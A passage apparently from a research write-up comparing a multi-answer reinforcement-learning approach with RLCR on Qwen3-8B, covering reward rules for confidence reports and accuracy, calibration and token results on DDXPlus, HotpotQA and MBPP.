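The model also loses its whole reward if it repeats an answer in its list. When a question has only one right answer, the model loses its formatting reward if its confidences add up to more than 1. Honest confidences never do, so this second rule doesn't penalize the best report.

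Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at once and compared it with three separate responses from an RLCR model. They too left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They tested the models on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus, where several diagnoses can count as right), HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks (MBPP). The accuracy and ECE below are for a single answer, which for the multi-answer model is the first on its list.

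| Test and method | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | ECE of one answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus: RLCR | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus: multi-answer | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA: multi-answer | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP: RLCR | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| MBPP: multi-answer | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

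The lists contained more right answers on every test and took fewer than half as many tokens. On medical diagnosis, though, the first answer in the list was right less often than a single RLCR answer. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the list, so it doesn't encourage the model to put its best answer first. Puri and colleagues found that the model usually treats the first answer as the most likely anyway.

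On HotpotQA, the ECE of the multi-answer model's first answer was more than twice that of the RLCR model. The multi-answer model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the right answer was on the list for only 27% of the questions. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency from before training that exploration during training didn't overcome. The reward penalizes this only slightly. If each of the three answers has a 9% chance of being right, stating one third for each lowers the expected reward by only about 0.06, whereas finding the right answer adds roughly 1.
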